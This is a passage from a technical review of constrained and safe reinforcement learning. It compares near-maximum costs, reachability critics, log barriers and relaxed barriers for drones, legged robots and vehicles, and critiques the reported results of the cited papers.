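$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{LME}_\kappa=\sum_t w_t\,c'(m_t)\,\nabla_\theta m_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\kappa c_t}}{\sum_k e^{\kappa c_k}}.$$

A step with a cost of 0.9 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with a cost of 0.8. With the exact maximum, the policy would train on the worst step alone.

Each update simulates 256 episodes of 300 steps. The program applies the LME with κ = 20 within each episode, then with κ = 5 across the 256 results, to get a single number Ĉ. The multiplier starts at 8 and follows

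$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+0.05\,(\hat C-0.35)\bigr).$$

The limit of 0.35 does not guarantee a clearance of 26 centimetres, the distance at which the step cost is 0.35, because low costs can offset high ones in both averages. An episode can have an LME of 0.35 with one step at about 11 centimetres if the other steps are distant. The batch could meet the limit with 3% of episodes at an LME of 1, which requires a collision, if the others were near 0.

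Tan and colleagues also prove that the multiplier stays bounded and that training keeps returning to policies within any given tolerance of the limit, but they do not prove that the last policy meets the limit. The proof assumes that the constraint's gradient has at least some fixed positive length whenever the policy is over the limit or close to it. An indicator cost violates this assumption under backpropagation. The theorem also requires the multiplier's step size to become negligible compared with the policy's, but in the experiments the multiplier's step size was 0.05 and the policy's was 0.0005.

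### The comparison on 10,240 scenarios

The policies trained with four cylinders of radius 0.7 metres. The test used 64 new layouts with 160 start-goal pairs in each, all with an obstacle in the way, and ran for 600 steps. "Reached goal" ignores collisions, since the simulated drone can fly through a cylinder. The clearance column gives the 5th percentile, across flights, of the smallest clearance in each flight, so 95% of flights stayed further than this from the obstacles.

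| Method | Task cost | LME | Collisions | Clearance (m) | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 1.17 | 0.571 | 0.44% | +0.018 | 100% |
| Fixed penalty, backpropagation | 1.70 | 0.019 | 0.00% | +0.665 | 100% |
| Fixed penalty, PPO | 3.48 | 0.027 | 0.18% | +0.504 | 90.5% |
| Bounded cost, λ = 4 | 0.34 | 1.122 | 99.23% | −0.662 | 100% |
| Bounded cost, λ = 16 | 6.76 | 0.450 | 8.66% | −0.044 | 67.9% |
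| Bounded cost, λ = 32 | 12.05 | 0.504 | 0.29% | +0.081 | 19.4% |
| CGPO, limit 5 | 6.40 | 0.129 | 4.12% | +0.042 | 10.3% |
| CGPO, limit 40 | 0.52 | 1.098 | 92.75% | −0.664 | 97.7% |

The safest policy was trained by backpropagation on the old fixed penalty. It never collided, always reached the goal, and kept 66.5 centimetres of clearance. The new method collided in about 45 scenarios and kept 1.8 centimetres, but its task cost, which measures how closely the drone follows its target velocity and how smoothly it flies, was 31% lower. Tan and colleagues describe this as a less conservative trade-off. However, they measure clearance from the drone's centre of mass, so a real drone with 1.8 centimetres of clearance would hit the obstacle. They suggest enlarging the obstacles in the policy's input.

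The new policy also exceeds its own limit of 0.35 on the test, with an average LME of 0.571. Aggregating across scenarios with κ = 5, as in training, could only raise that figure. The test is harder than training because every direct route is blocked, which may explain the gap. The longer episodes probably don't explain it, since extra steps far from obstacles lower the LME slightly. Under the constrained formulation, the best policy is again the one trained with a fixed penalty and backpropagation, which has the lowest task cost of those within the limit.

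The comparison with fixed multipliers is also odd, because the adaptive multiplier settled at 2.29, below the fixed value of 4 that led to collisions in 99% of flights. If both runs had found the best policy for their multiplier, the one with the higher multiplier would have been at least as safe. On the test averages, task cost plus 4 times the LME is 4.8 for the run trained with λ = 4, 3.5 for the adaptive run and 1.8 for the fixed penalty. The λ = 4 run therefore did badly even on the objective it was trained to minimize, and had probably settled on flying straight through the cylinders. Starting the multiplier at 8 may have led the adaptive run to fly around them before the multiplier came down. If so, the schedule helped, but this isn't evidence that 2.29 is the right multiplier.

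CGPO, the constrained method from the section on differentiable simulators, used the same bounded step cost but limited its sum. A limit of 5 over 300 steps allows an average cost of 0.017 per step, which corresponds to staying about a metre from every obstacle for the whole flight. This explains why few flights reached the goal. The results show that the limit is hard to choose, but with only two limits tested, they don't show how well CGPO would do at a limit between 5 and 40.

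The new method had its best result in a harder test, with eight obstacles and gaps as narrow as half a metre. It reached the goal in 99.0% of 2,112 scenarios, compared with 58.3% for the fixed penalty with backpropagation. Neither was safe. In the worst 5% of flights, the drone's centre went at least 19 centimetres into an obstacle with the new method and at least 38 with the fixed penalty. Tan and colleagues suggest that the fixed weight may need retuning for denser scenes. However, neither policy adjusts a weight after training, so the difference must come from how they learned to fly. The clearance in the middle of a half-metre gap is 25 centimetres, close to the distance that the new limit of 0.35 represents, while a policy that usually keeps 66 centimetres away has little experience of such gaps.

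They then ran the policy on a physical drone that had to avoid virtual cylinders. The drone completed ten test flights without entering a cylinder. It also completed a 12-leg circuit, during which it entered a cylinder once, by 8 centimetres.

### Why the bound and the maximum matter

Two further tests isolate the parts of the method. In the first, Tan and colleagues replaced the bounded cost with the unbounded cost from the fixed penalty, kept the LME, and set the limit to correspond to the same physical clearance. The multiplier rose throughout training, whereas it settled with the bounded cost.

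The cause is that the update can raise λ much more than it can lower it. At a clearance of 26 centimetres, the softplus part of the old penalty is 0.0006. If that were the limit, even a perfectly safe batch would barely lower λ, while a 10-centimetre intrusion, with a cost of about 8, would raise it sharply. With the bounded cost and a limit of 0.35, Ĉ can be at most 0.35 below the limit and 1.65 above it, so λ can come back down. For any steep cost whose limit is close to its minimum, λ would likewise rise much more easily than it falls.

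The second test measured how well each way of combining step costs separates flights with a collision from flights without one. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flight with a collision scores higher than a randomly chosen flight without one. The AUROC was 0.998 for the LME, 1.000 for the exact maximum and 0.697 for the sum.

The maximum scores 1.000 by construction, because the step cost rises steadily as clearance falls. The sum does badly for the same reason as in the table of routes. Flying for 300 steps at a clearance of half a metre gives a total cost of 41, while clipping a cylinder for ten steps at 1 metre per second gives less than 30, even including the approach and departure. A count of unsafe steps would also score 1.000, since it is zero for every clean flight. The result is therefore evidence against summing near-miss costs, but not against summing indicator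 costs.

### AutoCost and the search for a better cost

Interest in charging near misses began with methods that don't differentiate the cost. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set out to remove the limit noted by Ray and colleagues, that agents must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They replaced the cost with a *safety index*

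$$\phi=\sigma_0+\delta^n-m^n-k\,\dot m,$$

where ṁ is the rate of change of the distance m, and σ₀, n and k are positive constants. The policy must reduce φ whenever it is positive. With σ₀ = 0, n = k = 1 and δ = 0.5, a robot one metre away has φ = 0.3 if it approaches at 0.8 metres per second, and φ = −0.2 at 0.3 metres per second. The index flags the fast approach while the robot is still safe.

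He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, looked for a cost that would give ordinary algorithms zero violations. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both failed to reach zero in Safety Gym even with a budget of zero. Negative budgets made CPO safe but greatly reduced its return, and did nothing for PPO-Lagrangian. They next tried a dense cost by hand, charging for every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard:

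$$c_t=\max(m_{t-1}-m_t,\;0).$$

CPO quickly stopped violating the constraint, but its return suffered. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with a satisfactory return. A version without the maximum failed under both algorithms. He and colleagues attribute the failure to its negative values, which can cancel the positive ones. The undiscounted costs add up to the first distance minus the last, so a robot that drives through a hazard and out the other side incurs no net cost. A third version, which assigned a cost of 1 to any step that didn't increase the distance, removed almost all violations but ruined the return.

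They therefore used an evolutionary search to design the cost. Each candidate was a neural network with 41 parameters that took the robot's obstacle sensor readings as input, and its output was added to the original cost. For each of 50 candidates, the program trained one robot with CPO and one with PPO-Lagrangian. It kept the 10% of candidates with the fewest violations or, once enough candidates had reached zero violations, those with the highest return. It then changed their parameters at random to make the next 50.

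The winning network assigned a cost to positions just outside the hazard. With it, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both reached zero violations on several tasks it had not been designed for, but lost some return. With the four-legged Doggo robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, and CPO learned nothing useful. Tripling the safety margin by hand also removed violations, but with a much lower return.

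He and colleagues present all this as a failure of indicator costs, but for circular hazards their appendix defines the original cost as a hinge equal to the robot's depth inside the zone. On those tasks, the baseline already penalized depth but did not penalize near misses.

Searches like this take a lot of compute because every candidate needs two full training runs. Later work pursues the same goal in other ways. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model is given a task description, told to treat some near violations as unsafe, and asked to write the cost function. The output is still 0 or 1, so this enlarges the unsafe region without adding a slope. The driving costs in *BAP-SRL* (2026) combine a binary cost for collisions with a continuous one that rises as the time to collision approaches zero. *From Cumulative Constraints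 to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a practical reason for counting close approaches in highway merging: collisions are too rare in short simulations to compare methods, while low separations are common.

### An exponential penalty in group-based training

A graded cost can also help when sampling methods get no signal from the indicator. *ABot-N1* (2026) presents a robot navigation system in which a vision-language model marks a point in the camera image and a faster model steers towards it. After supervised training, the first model learns by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each situation the program samples a group of answers, scores them, and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with a high advantage more likely. The safety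 part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{safety}}=\begin{cases}-a & \text{if } m\ge\delta,\\ -a\,e^{\beta(\delta-m)} & \text{if } m<\delta,\end{cases}$$

where m is the distance to the nearest obstacle or forbidden area, such as a traffic lane, and a sets the scale. The flat part means that passing through a doorway costs nothing extra as long as the robot keeps its distance.

GRPO never differentiates this reward, but the exponential still helps because it distinguishes between unsafe answers. If every answer in a group is unsafe, an indicator gives them all the same score, so their safety advantages are zero. With the exponential and β = 5 per metre, if four answers fall 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres short of the safe distance and nothing else differs, their advantages are about +1.1, +0.6, −0.2 and −1.5. The model therefore learns to favour the answers that fall least short.

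The steep penalty has a drawback. By a first-order approximation, the variance of the safety reward within a group is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_{\text{safety}})\approx\bigl[a\beta\,e^{\beta(\delta-\bar m)}\bigr]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(m),$$

where m̄ is the group's average distance. With β = 5, moving the group from 10 to 30 centimetres short multiplies this variance by 7.4. Since GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, a large safety variance drowns out the reward for choosing the right target.

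*ABot-N1*'s training scheme therefore discards situations in which the target reward would contribute less than a set share of the variance, so the model never trains on the deepest intrusions, where the penalty is largest. It sorts the remaining situations into safe, critical and dangerous, and mixes them in the ratio 5:3:2. Signal-to-noise is highest in the safe cases and lowest in the dangerous ones, but the dangerous cases also have the largest gradients, and averaging over a batch cancels some of their noise.

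The model could also avoid the penalty without doing the task, by withholding its target or keeping the robot still. *ABot-N1* counters both by balancing the sizes of the two rewards and heavily penalizing missing answers. The full system reached its goal in 95.4% of indoor and 92.9% of outdoor episodes, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the penalty, and the outdoor test counts an episode as a success even with one or two collisions.

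### Learning the worst future violation

Tan and colleagues compute their near-maximum from complete simulated episodes. Reachability methods instead learn the maximum one step at a time, much as a cost critic learns a sum. Write h = δ − m for the violation, which is positive when the step is unsafe. With a deterministic policy and dynamics, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the worst violation from state s onwards and show that it satisfies

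$$V_h(s)=\max\{h(s),\;V_h(s')\},$$

where s′ is the next state. If the violations along an episode are −0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4, the values from first to last are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.4. The first state already has a positive value, though its own margin is fine. The violations add up to −1.0, which hides the problem.

States from which the policy stays safe forever have V_h ≤ 0, and the largest such set over all policies is the *feasible set*. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a wall and can only brake, it is outside the feasible set even though it has not yet hit the wall.

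The algorithm trains a critic Q_h(s, a) towards a discounted target:

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\;Q_h(s',a')\}.$$

*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) also uses a discounted worst violation. In the version built on SAC, the policy minimizes −Q_R + λ(s)Q_h by differentiating through both critics. The multiplier λ(s) is a network that takes the state as input, because the constraint applies to each state separately. Since h varies smoothly with the margin, Q_h can learn a slope directly from the values of h, whereas the critic in SAC-Lagrangian has to infer one from costs that are either zero or one.

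Yu and colleagues first tested the method on a simple system with a known feasible set, and the learned set matched it closely. They then trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a circle that extended beyond its allowed height range of 0.5 to 1.5 metres. Over five runs, the reachability method learned to avoid violations and tracked the allowed part of the circle accurately. SAC-Lagrangian earned a higher return but broke the height limits, and a barrier-based method stayed safe by flying only horizontally. The reachability method had more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the feasible set.

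*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) argues that the worst violation is a weak training signal. If a robot enters the zone twice and learns to avoid the shallower violation, V_h at the start doesn't change. The robot can also commit any number of smaller violations without raising it. And if the outcome is random, the recursion above no longer defines the worst case properly.

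Their method, RESPO, learns the probability of any future violation instead:

$$p(s)=\max\bigl\{\mathbf 1[m<\delta],\;\mathbb E\,[p(s')]\bigr\}.$$

This is 1 at an unsafe state, and otherwise the average over the possible next states. From a safe start it is one minus the joint safe probability. The indicator is back, but only in a training target, as with a cost critic. The policy then maximizes

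$$(1-p)\,\bigl(V_R-\lambda V_C\bigr)-p\,V_C,$$

where V_R is the expected future reward and V_C the expected sum of future violations, weighted by depth. Where a violation is unlikely, the policy pursues reward subject to a cost of zero. Where one is nearly certain, it concentrates on limiting the damage. Ideally p describes the safest possible policy, so RESPO updates it more slowly than the policy and the critics.

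In Safety Gym's PointButton task, the method of Yu and colleagues earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. On a version of HalfCheetah with a speed limit, RESPO had the highest reward of the safe methods and no violations. When Ganai and colleagues kept p but replaced the sum V_C with the worst violation, costs rose sharply. PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward. These results favour a sum as the training signal. They seem to contradict Tan and colleagues, but V_C adds nothing for states outside the unsafe region, so it excludes the near misses that made the sum work poorly for quadrotors.

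Discounting distorts these learned probabilities. In practice RESPO trains p towards max{**1**[m < δ], γp(s′)}, so with γ = 0.99 a certain violation 100 steps ahead counts as only 37% likely, which makes the policy look safer than it is. When a method instead learns the probability of reaching a goal safely, discounting makes the estimate too conservative, because success looks less likely than it is. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a compensation factor and finds that the estimate becomes much less conservative. The same paper reports that rival methods often kept their costs low by staying in safe areas and never finishing the task.

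Reachability can also be used to define an ordinary cost. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns the set of safe motions for a car, converts it into a continuous cost between 0 and 1, and limits the expected discounted sum of that cost. The policy gets a signal before an unavoidable collision occurs, but the limit again applies to the total rather than to each step.

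## Barriers on the margin and on the budget

A barrier is a penalty that grows without bound as a policy approaches a limit from the safe side. In problems with threshold costs, researchers put barriers on both the margin and the budget. A barrier on the margin, such as −log(m − δ), replaces the indicator at each step. A barrier on the budget, such as −log(d − J_C), replaces the constraint that the expected episode cost J_C must not exceed d, but J_C is still the expected number of unsafe steps.

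The difference matters most when training backpropagates through a differentiable simulator. A margin barrier has a slope to backpropagate, but a budget barrier only multiplies the gradient of J_C by a weight. With an indicator cost, the pathwise estimate of that gradient is zero, so the product is zero whatever the weight.

### Interior-point policy optimization

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, brought the budget barrier to deep reinforcement learning. Their method, interior-point policy optimization, maximizes

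$$J_R(\theta)+\frac1t\,\log\bigl(d-J_C(\theta)\bigr),$$

with PPO's clipped objective standing in for J_R. Here t is a positive setting that controls how sharp the barrier is, not a step number. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla J_R-\frac{1}{t\,(d-J_C)}\,\nabla J_C.$$

The fraction plays the role of the multiplier λ, but it depends only on the current expected cost, not on past violations. It stays small until that cost is close to the budget d, so the policy can pursue reward almost freely until then. With d = 25 and t = 20, the fraction is 0.01 at an expected cost of 20, 0.05 at 24, 0.5 at 24.9 and 5 at 24.99.

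Because the weight changes with the cost, a barrier can produce policies that no fixed penalty can. In the earlier example, the robot either drives through the zone (return 10, cost 10) or goes around it (return 6, no cost). If the budget is 5 and the robot drives through with probability q, the barrier objective is 6 + 4q + log(5 − 10q)/t. Its only maximum is where the unused budget, 5 − 10q, equals 2.5/t. With t = 20, the robot drives through in 48.75% of episodes and gets an average return of 7.95, just short of the best possible 8. The weight at that point is 0.4, the same as the penalty per unsafe step found earlier.

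Liu and colleagues prove that the loss in return is at most 1/t per constraint, and in this example the loss is exactly 1/t. They use the barrier's weight at the final policy as a multiplier. The Lagrangian at that policy is then J_R plus the weight times d − J_C, which equals J_R + 1/t. If the final policy maximizes the Lagrangian at this weight, no policy within the budget can have a return above the final policy's J_R + 1/t. However, they infer that the policy is a maximum because the gradient is zero. This is valid for concave problems, but a neural network policy can have a zero gradient without being the best one.

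A larger t therefore brings the policy closer to the limit and raises its return. Liu and colleagues found that a larger t also slows convergence. They suggest a binary search for t, which works because return and cost both rise with t. Each value tried still needs its own training run, as it does when tuning a fixed penalty.

### Infeasible starts and noisy costs

The logarithm is defined only while J_C is below d, so training has to start from a policy that already meets the budget, and an untrained policy often doesn't. In Point-Gather, where a simulated robot collects apples and must avoid bombs, Liu and colleagues report that the initial policy hit about 0.8 bombs per episode, while the limit in their main experiment was 0.1. Their published algorithm has no separate step for an initial policy that exceeds the limit.

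Applying the gradient formula anyway would turn the penalty into a bonus for unsafe steps, because the weight would be negative. At a cost of 30, with d = 25 and t = 20, the weight is 1/(20 × −5), or −0.01.

Noise can cause the same reversal for a policy that is within its budget. Suppose the expected cost is 24 and episode costs have a standard deviation of 10. The average over a batch of 20 episodes then has a standard error of 2.2, and it exceeds the budget of 25 in about a third of batches. An average of 24.9 gives a weight of 0.5, ten times the correct value, and an average of 25.1 gives −0.5.

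More episodes reduce the noise, but the number required grows quickly near the limit. For a small error e in the measured cost, the error in the weight is about

$$\frac{e}{t\,(d-J_C)^2}.$$

To keep this constant, e must shrink in proportion to the square of the unspent budget, d − J_C. Since e is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, that number must grow as (d − J_C)⁻⁴, so it must be 16 times as large when the unspent budget halves.

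### Guarantees for log-barrier policy gradients

A large step can also carry the policy over the limit, even when the gradient is exact. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) address both problems with the LB-SGD algorithm in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm follows the barrier's gradient with a step size that adapts to the distance from the limit. They prove that, with high probability, every point the algorithm visits during training satisfies the constraints. The proof assumes that the set of allowed parameters is bounded and that the objective and constraints have limited slope and curvature.

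Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, adapt LB-SGD to reinforcement learning. At each update the program runs the current policy and calculates a cautious estimate b of the unspent budget. It also calculates an upper bound v on how fast the cost changes in the direction of the update. With M as a bound on curvature, the step in θ has a length of at most

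$$\frac{b}{2v+\sqrt{Mb}}.$$

Over a step of length ℓ, the cost can rise by at most vℓ + Mℓ²/2. Substituting the longest allowed step shows that this bound is at most b/2. An update can therefore use at most half of the remaining budget b, and the steps shrink as the policy nears the limit.

This theory covers indicator costs because it requires the per-step cost to be bounded, but not continuous in the state. The curvature bound applies to the expected cost, which policy noise makes smooth, and Ni and Kamgarpour use score-function gradients, which don't require differentiating the cost. They also require the gradient and curvature of log π to be bounded, which holds for a Gaussian policy only if the program clips the actions.

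Their guarantee rests on four further assumptions:

- Training starts from a known policy with some budget to spare.
- Near the limit, there is always a direction in θ that lowers the cost at no less than some fixed rate. Without it, the policy can get so close to the limit that accurate estimates become unaffordable. The one-step example meets this condition: with a budget of 0.05 and σ = 0.2, the slope at the limit is −0.52 per metre.
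- The policy stays random enough to keep exploring. Common policies for discrete actions violate this as they become deterministic, unless the designer restricts their parameters.
- The family of policies is rich enough to come close to the best policy. Any shortfall adds an error that more data can't remove.

Under these conditions, every policy during training meets the budget with high probability, and the last one is close to optimal. Usmanova and colleagues' general analysis guarantees only a policy where the gradient is nearly zero, which may perform poorly.

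The method needs a lot of data. The number of samples grows as ε⁻⁶, where ε is the target error, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with ε⁻⁴ for a method that meets the budget only on average over training. For one constraint, their bound also contains a factor of (1 − γ)⁻²², which is 10⁴⁴ when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The bound describes how the data requirement scales, but it is too large to use for planning an experiment.

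In a small grid world, LB-SGD stayed within its constraint without the manual step-size tuning that IPO and a multiplier method needed. LB-SGD also found the best policy with fewer samples than the multiplier method, although it needed more samples per update near the limit.

Ni and Kamgarpour call this property safe exploration, but it limits only the expected discounted cost of each policy. With a large enough budget, every training episode could still contain a violation.

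### IPO in experiments

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and with a multiplier method that used the same PPO objective, on three simulated robot tasks with ten runs each. IPO earned more reward than CPO at a lower safety cost on all three tasks. The multiplier method matched IPO on Point-Gather but varied more during training. It did worst on Point-Circle, where a robot earns reward for circling but must stay within a smaller safe region. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to a poor choice of initial multiplier and learning rate.

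They also loosened the limit in Point-Gather from 0.1 to 1 bomb per episode. CPO's cost rose to about 1, while IPO's fell to about 0.25, although both earned nearly as much reward as their unconstrained counterparts. This fits the formula, because the barrier's weight is positive at every cost below the limit, so it keeps pushing the cost down even after the limit is met.

IPO has done less well in later tests. In the 2026 benchmark by Belouadah and colleagues, its average cost exceeded the budget of 25 on eight of nine tasks, mostly by a small amount, though it reached 30.4 on the humanoid and 34.7 on CarButton. On Hopper, IPO earned a return of only 186, compared with 1,692 for CSPO. The logarithm is undefined when the cost is above the budget, so these results depend partly on how the software handles a policy that has already exceeded it.

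The same benchmark included C-TRPO, which puts the barrier in the limit on update size so that every allowed update produces a safe policy. It met the budget on all five locomotion tasks but on only one of the four navigation tasks.

### Extending the barrier past the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, repair the barrier by replacing its steepest part with a straight line. Their method, PCPO, shares its abbreviation with an unrelated projection method from 2020. In the notation used for IPO, the weight on the cost gradient is

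$$\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{t\,(d-J_C)} & \text{if } d-J_C\ge 1/t^2,\\[6pt] t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The two parts agree at the switch. With t = 20, the switch comes when 0.0025 of the budget is left, and the weight stays at 20 after that. A policy with a cost of 30 therefore gets a strong push toward lower cost, and a noisy estimate can no longer reverse the sign. Past the limit, the method is a fixed penalty of t per unsafe step, so it brings the policy back within the limit only if t exceeds the return that an extra unsafe step can earn.

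Yang and colleagues present the early penalty as their main advance over multiplier methods, but they overstate the difference when they describe those methods as reacting only after a violation. A lagging multiplier also penalizes policies that are back within budget, and IPO already penalized cost before the limit. The straight extension is the clearer improvement on IPO.

PCPO also gives an exploration bonus when the policy is close to the limit. The bonus grows with the absolute value of an action's cost advantage, relative to the remaining budget. Because of the absolute value, an action that raises the expected cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount, although Yang and colleagues say that the bonus doesn't reward unsafe deviations.

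They tested PCPO on four speed-limited walkers with six runs each, setting each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained policy. The table gives the return, with the episode cost in brackets:

| Task | Cost limit | IPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,096 (247) | 1,307 (259) | 1,342 (239) |
| Walker | 333 | 3,138 (344) | 2,785 (295) | 3,572 (313) |
| Ant | 465 | 3,966 (505) | 3,444 (467) | 3,752 (449) |
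| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,835 (476) | 3,303 (515) | 3,747 (432) |

IPO exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks. PCPO met it on all four, with the highest return of any method that did so, including EPO. These limits are 10 to 19 times the usual budget of 25, so the experiment provides little evidence about strict budgets, where a policy produces fewer violations to learn from.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the barrier to a safety critic's predictions instead of a batch average. Its method, CSAC-LB, is a version of SAC that uses a log barrier with a linear extension. The paper reports state-of-the-art performance on several constrained control tasks without pre-training, and a test on a real four-legged robot. The barrier is still on cumulative cost, but it acts separately at each state and action. With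 an indicator cost, its gradient would depend on the critic's slope, as in SAC-Lagrangian.

### A barrier on the margin

Now put the barrier on the margin itself. With w as its weight, each step costs −w log(m − δ), and the gradient is

$$-\frac{w}{m-\delta}\,\nabla_\theta m.$$

With w = 1, the slope with respect to the margin is −2 at half a metre outside the zone, −10 at 10 centimetres and −100 at one centimetre. The slope shrinks slowly with distance and never reaches zero, so the barrier, like the exponential cost, keeps rewarding extra clearance when the robot is already safe.

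When a step is unsafe, m − δ is zero or negative and its logarithm is undefined. Inside the zone, the gradient formula still gives a number, but it has the wrong sign. One centimetre inside, the slope is +100, which would push the robot deeper. A program that computes the logarithm directly gets an undefined value, and one such value makes the average over the whole batch undefined.

Gaussian exploration makes this unavoidable, because a normal distribution gives every margin some probability. In the one-step example with σ = 0.2, a policy that aims three standard deviations to the safe side of the threshold is still unsafe 0.13% of the time. If each step of a 1,000-step episode independently had that risk, 74% of episodes would contain at least one unsafe step.

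Dropping the unsafe samples doesn't solve the problem. With p for the density of the margin, the average size of the slope over the safe samples is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{w\,p(\delta+u)}{u}\,du,$$

which is infinite whenever p is continuous and positive at the threshold. Any particular batch gives a finite average, but larger batches don't settle on a value because rare samples just outside the threshold dominate. Bounded noise avoids this, but only if the policy starts far enough away that every possible step is safe.

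The budget barrier tolerates Gaussian noise much better because it takes the logarithm of an average, so individual steps may be unsafe as long as their expected number is below d. With a budget of zero, this barrier fails too, because a Gaussian policy of this kind always has a positive expected cost.

### The relaxed barrier

The usual repair follows the logarithm down to a small distance r from the threshold and then switches to a parabola. Grandia, Farshidian and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback MPC for Torque-Controlled Legged Robots*, use this form. With h = m − δ,

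$$B(h)=\begin{cases}-\ln h & \text{if } h\ge r,\\[4pt] \dfrac12\left[\left(\dfrac{h-2r}{r}\right)^2-1\right]-\ln r & \text{if } h<r.\end{cases}$$

The two parts have the same value, slope and curvature at h = r. With r = 10 centimetres and distances in metres, the barrier gives:

| Distance outside the threshold h | Barrier | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.7 | −2 |
| 0.1 m | 2.3 | −10 |
| 0 | 3.8 | −20 |
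| −0.1 m | 6.3 | −30 |
| −0.5 m | 26.3 | −70 |

The gradient now exists everywhere, points out of the zone, and grows stronger with depth, whereas the slope of a softplus cost levels off inside the zone.

The relaxed barrier is finite at the threshold, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose nothing is random and the robot earns p more reward for every metre it moves towards the obstacle. The barrier's slope at the threshold is 2w/r in magnitude. The robot stops outside the zone if this is larger than p, and otherwise settles on the edge or inside. Grandia and colleagues note a similar condition from earlier work: the relaxed problem can have the same solution as the original if the penalty's gradient is larger than the constraint's multiplier. Reducing r strengthens the barrier, but its curvature near the threshold is w/r², so halving r quadruples the curvature there.

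Grandia and colleagues used the relaxed barrier in model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion from a model instead of training a policy. They relaxed the barrier because their planner simulates each new plan before improving it, and they couldn't ensure that these simulations stayed within the limits. *Second-Order Stein Variational Dynamic Optimization* (2024) gives a similar reason for using the same parabola: a pure log barrier can't be used on trajectories that break a constraint, so it is poorly suited to exploration.

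The robot was ANYmal, which has four legs. Its feet slip if the sideways force is too large for the downward force, so the margin for each foot is

$$0.7\,F_z-\sqrt{F_x^2+F_y^2+\epsilon^2},$$

where 0.7 is the friction coefficient, F_z is the force pressing the foot against the ground, F_x and F_y are the sideways forces, and ε is a small constant that removes a kink at zero force. Without the barrier, a plan to lift one foot while leaning towards it required another foot to pull on the ground, which is impossible. With the barrier, the plan met all the constraints. The robot also walked using only its onboard computers, which updated the plan about 15 times a second.

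This work also shows that a relaxed barrier needs a margin that remains valid when the constraint is violated. A common way to remove the square root is to compare the squares of the two forces. A pure log barrier can use this squared margin because it keeps the solution inside the safe region. But squaring also makes a foot that pulls on the ground count as safe, and with a relaxed barrier the solution can cross into that false safe region and stay there.

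### Relaxed barriers in reinforcement learning

*Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (2021) adds barriers on state and control limits to the cost of an actor-critic method for vehicles, because the policy improves by gradient descent, which needs a continuous cost. The paper replaces the barrier's logarithm with a relaxed version near the limit.

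The relaxed barrier is also useful with sampling methods. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-legged robot to do a front flip with PPO. The reward at each step included relaxed barriers on joint positions, joint speeds and the load that landing puts on the gears. Like the graded penalties discussed earlier, these terms give PPO a larger penalty for a severe overload than for a slight one.

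The policy in the first hardware tests was trained without a penalty on gear load, and an ankle gear broke when the robot landed its second flip. A policy trained with the penalty completed eight flips without damage. The estimated peak torque on the gear fell from about 21 to 17 newton-metres, as the robot learned to land on one corner of its foot and roll.

Kang and colleagues did not rely on the barrier alone. They explain that because a landing is so brief, a policy may allow an occasional overload for the sake of its long-term return, which is a weakness of any finite barrier. They therefore also ended the training episode with a probability of 50% whenever the load exceeded a critical value. This rule is itself a threshold, but that is not a problem for PPO. The hardware tests compared policies with and without the whole package, so they don't separate the effect of the barrier from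 that of the early endings.

### A relaxed barrier in language-model training

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, uses a relaxed log barrier to train language models on human preferences. The method, MOPO, maximizes one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. In one set of experiments, the designer sets a minimum level of harmlessness. Each threshold applies to the model's expected performance on an objective rather than to a margin for each answer, so this is a counterpart of the budget barrier. A model could meet the harmlessness threshold and still give some harmful answers.

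The barrier has the parameters σ and σ², where σ is unrelated to policy noise. If σ is the weight and σ² is the distance at which the parabola begins, the slope at the limit is 2/σ. As σ shrinks, this slope gets steeper and the penalty well inside the limit approaches zero. Agnihotri plots the barrier as σ falls from 1 to 0.01, and it approaches a penalty of zero where the constraint holds and infinity where it doesn't. Yang and colleagues pair their two settings the same way, with a weight of 1/t and a switch at 1/t².

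## Counting violations after training

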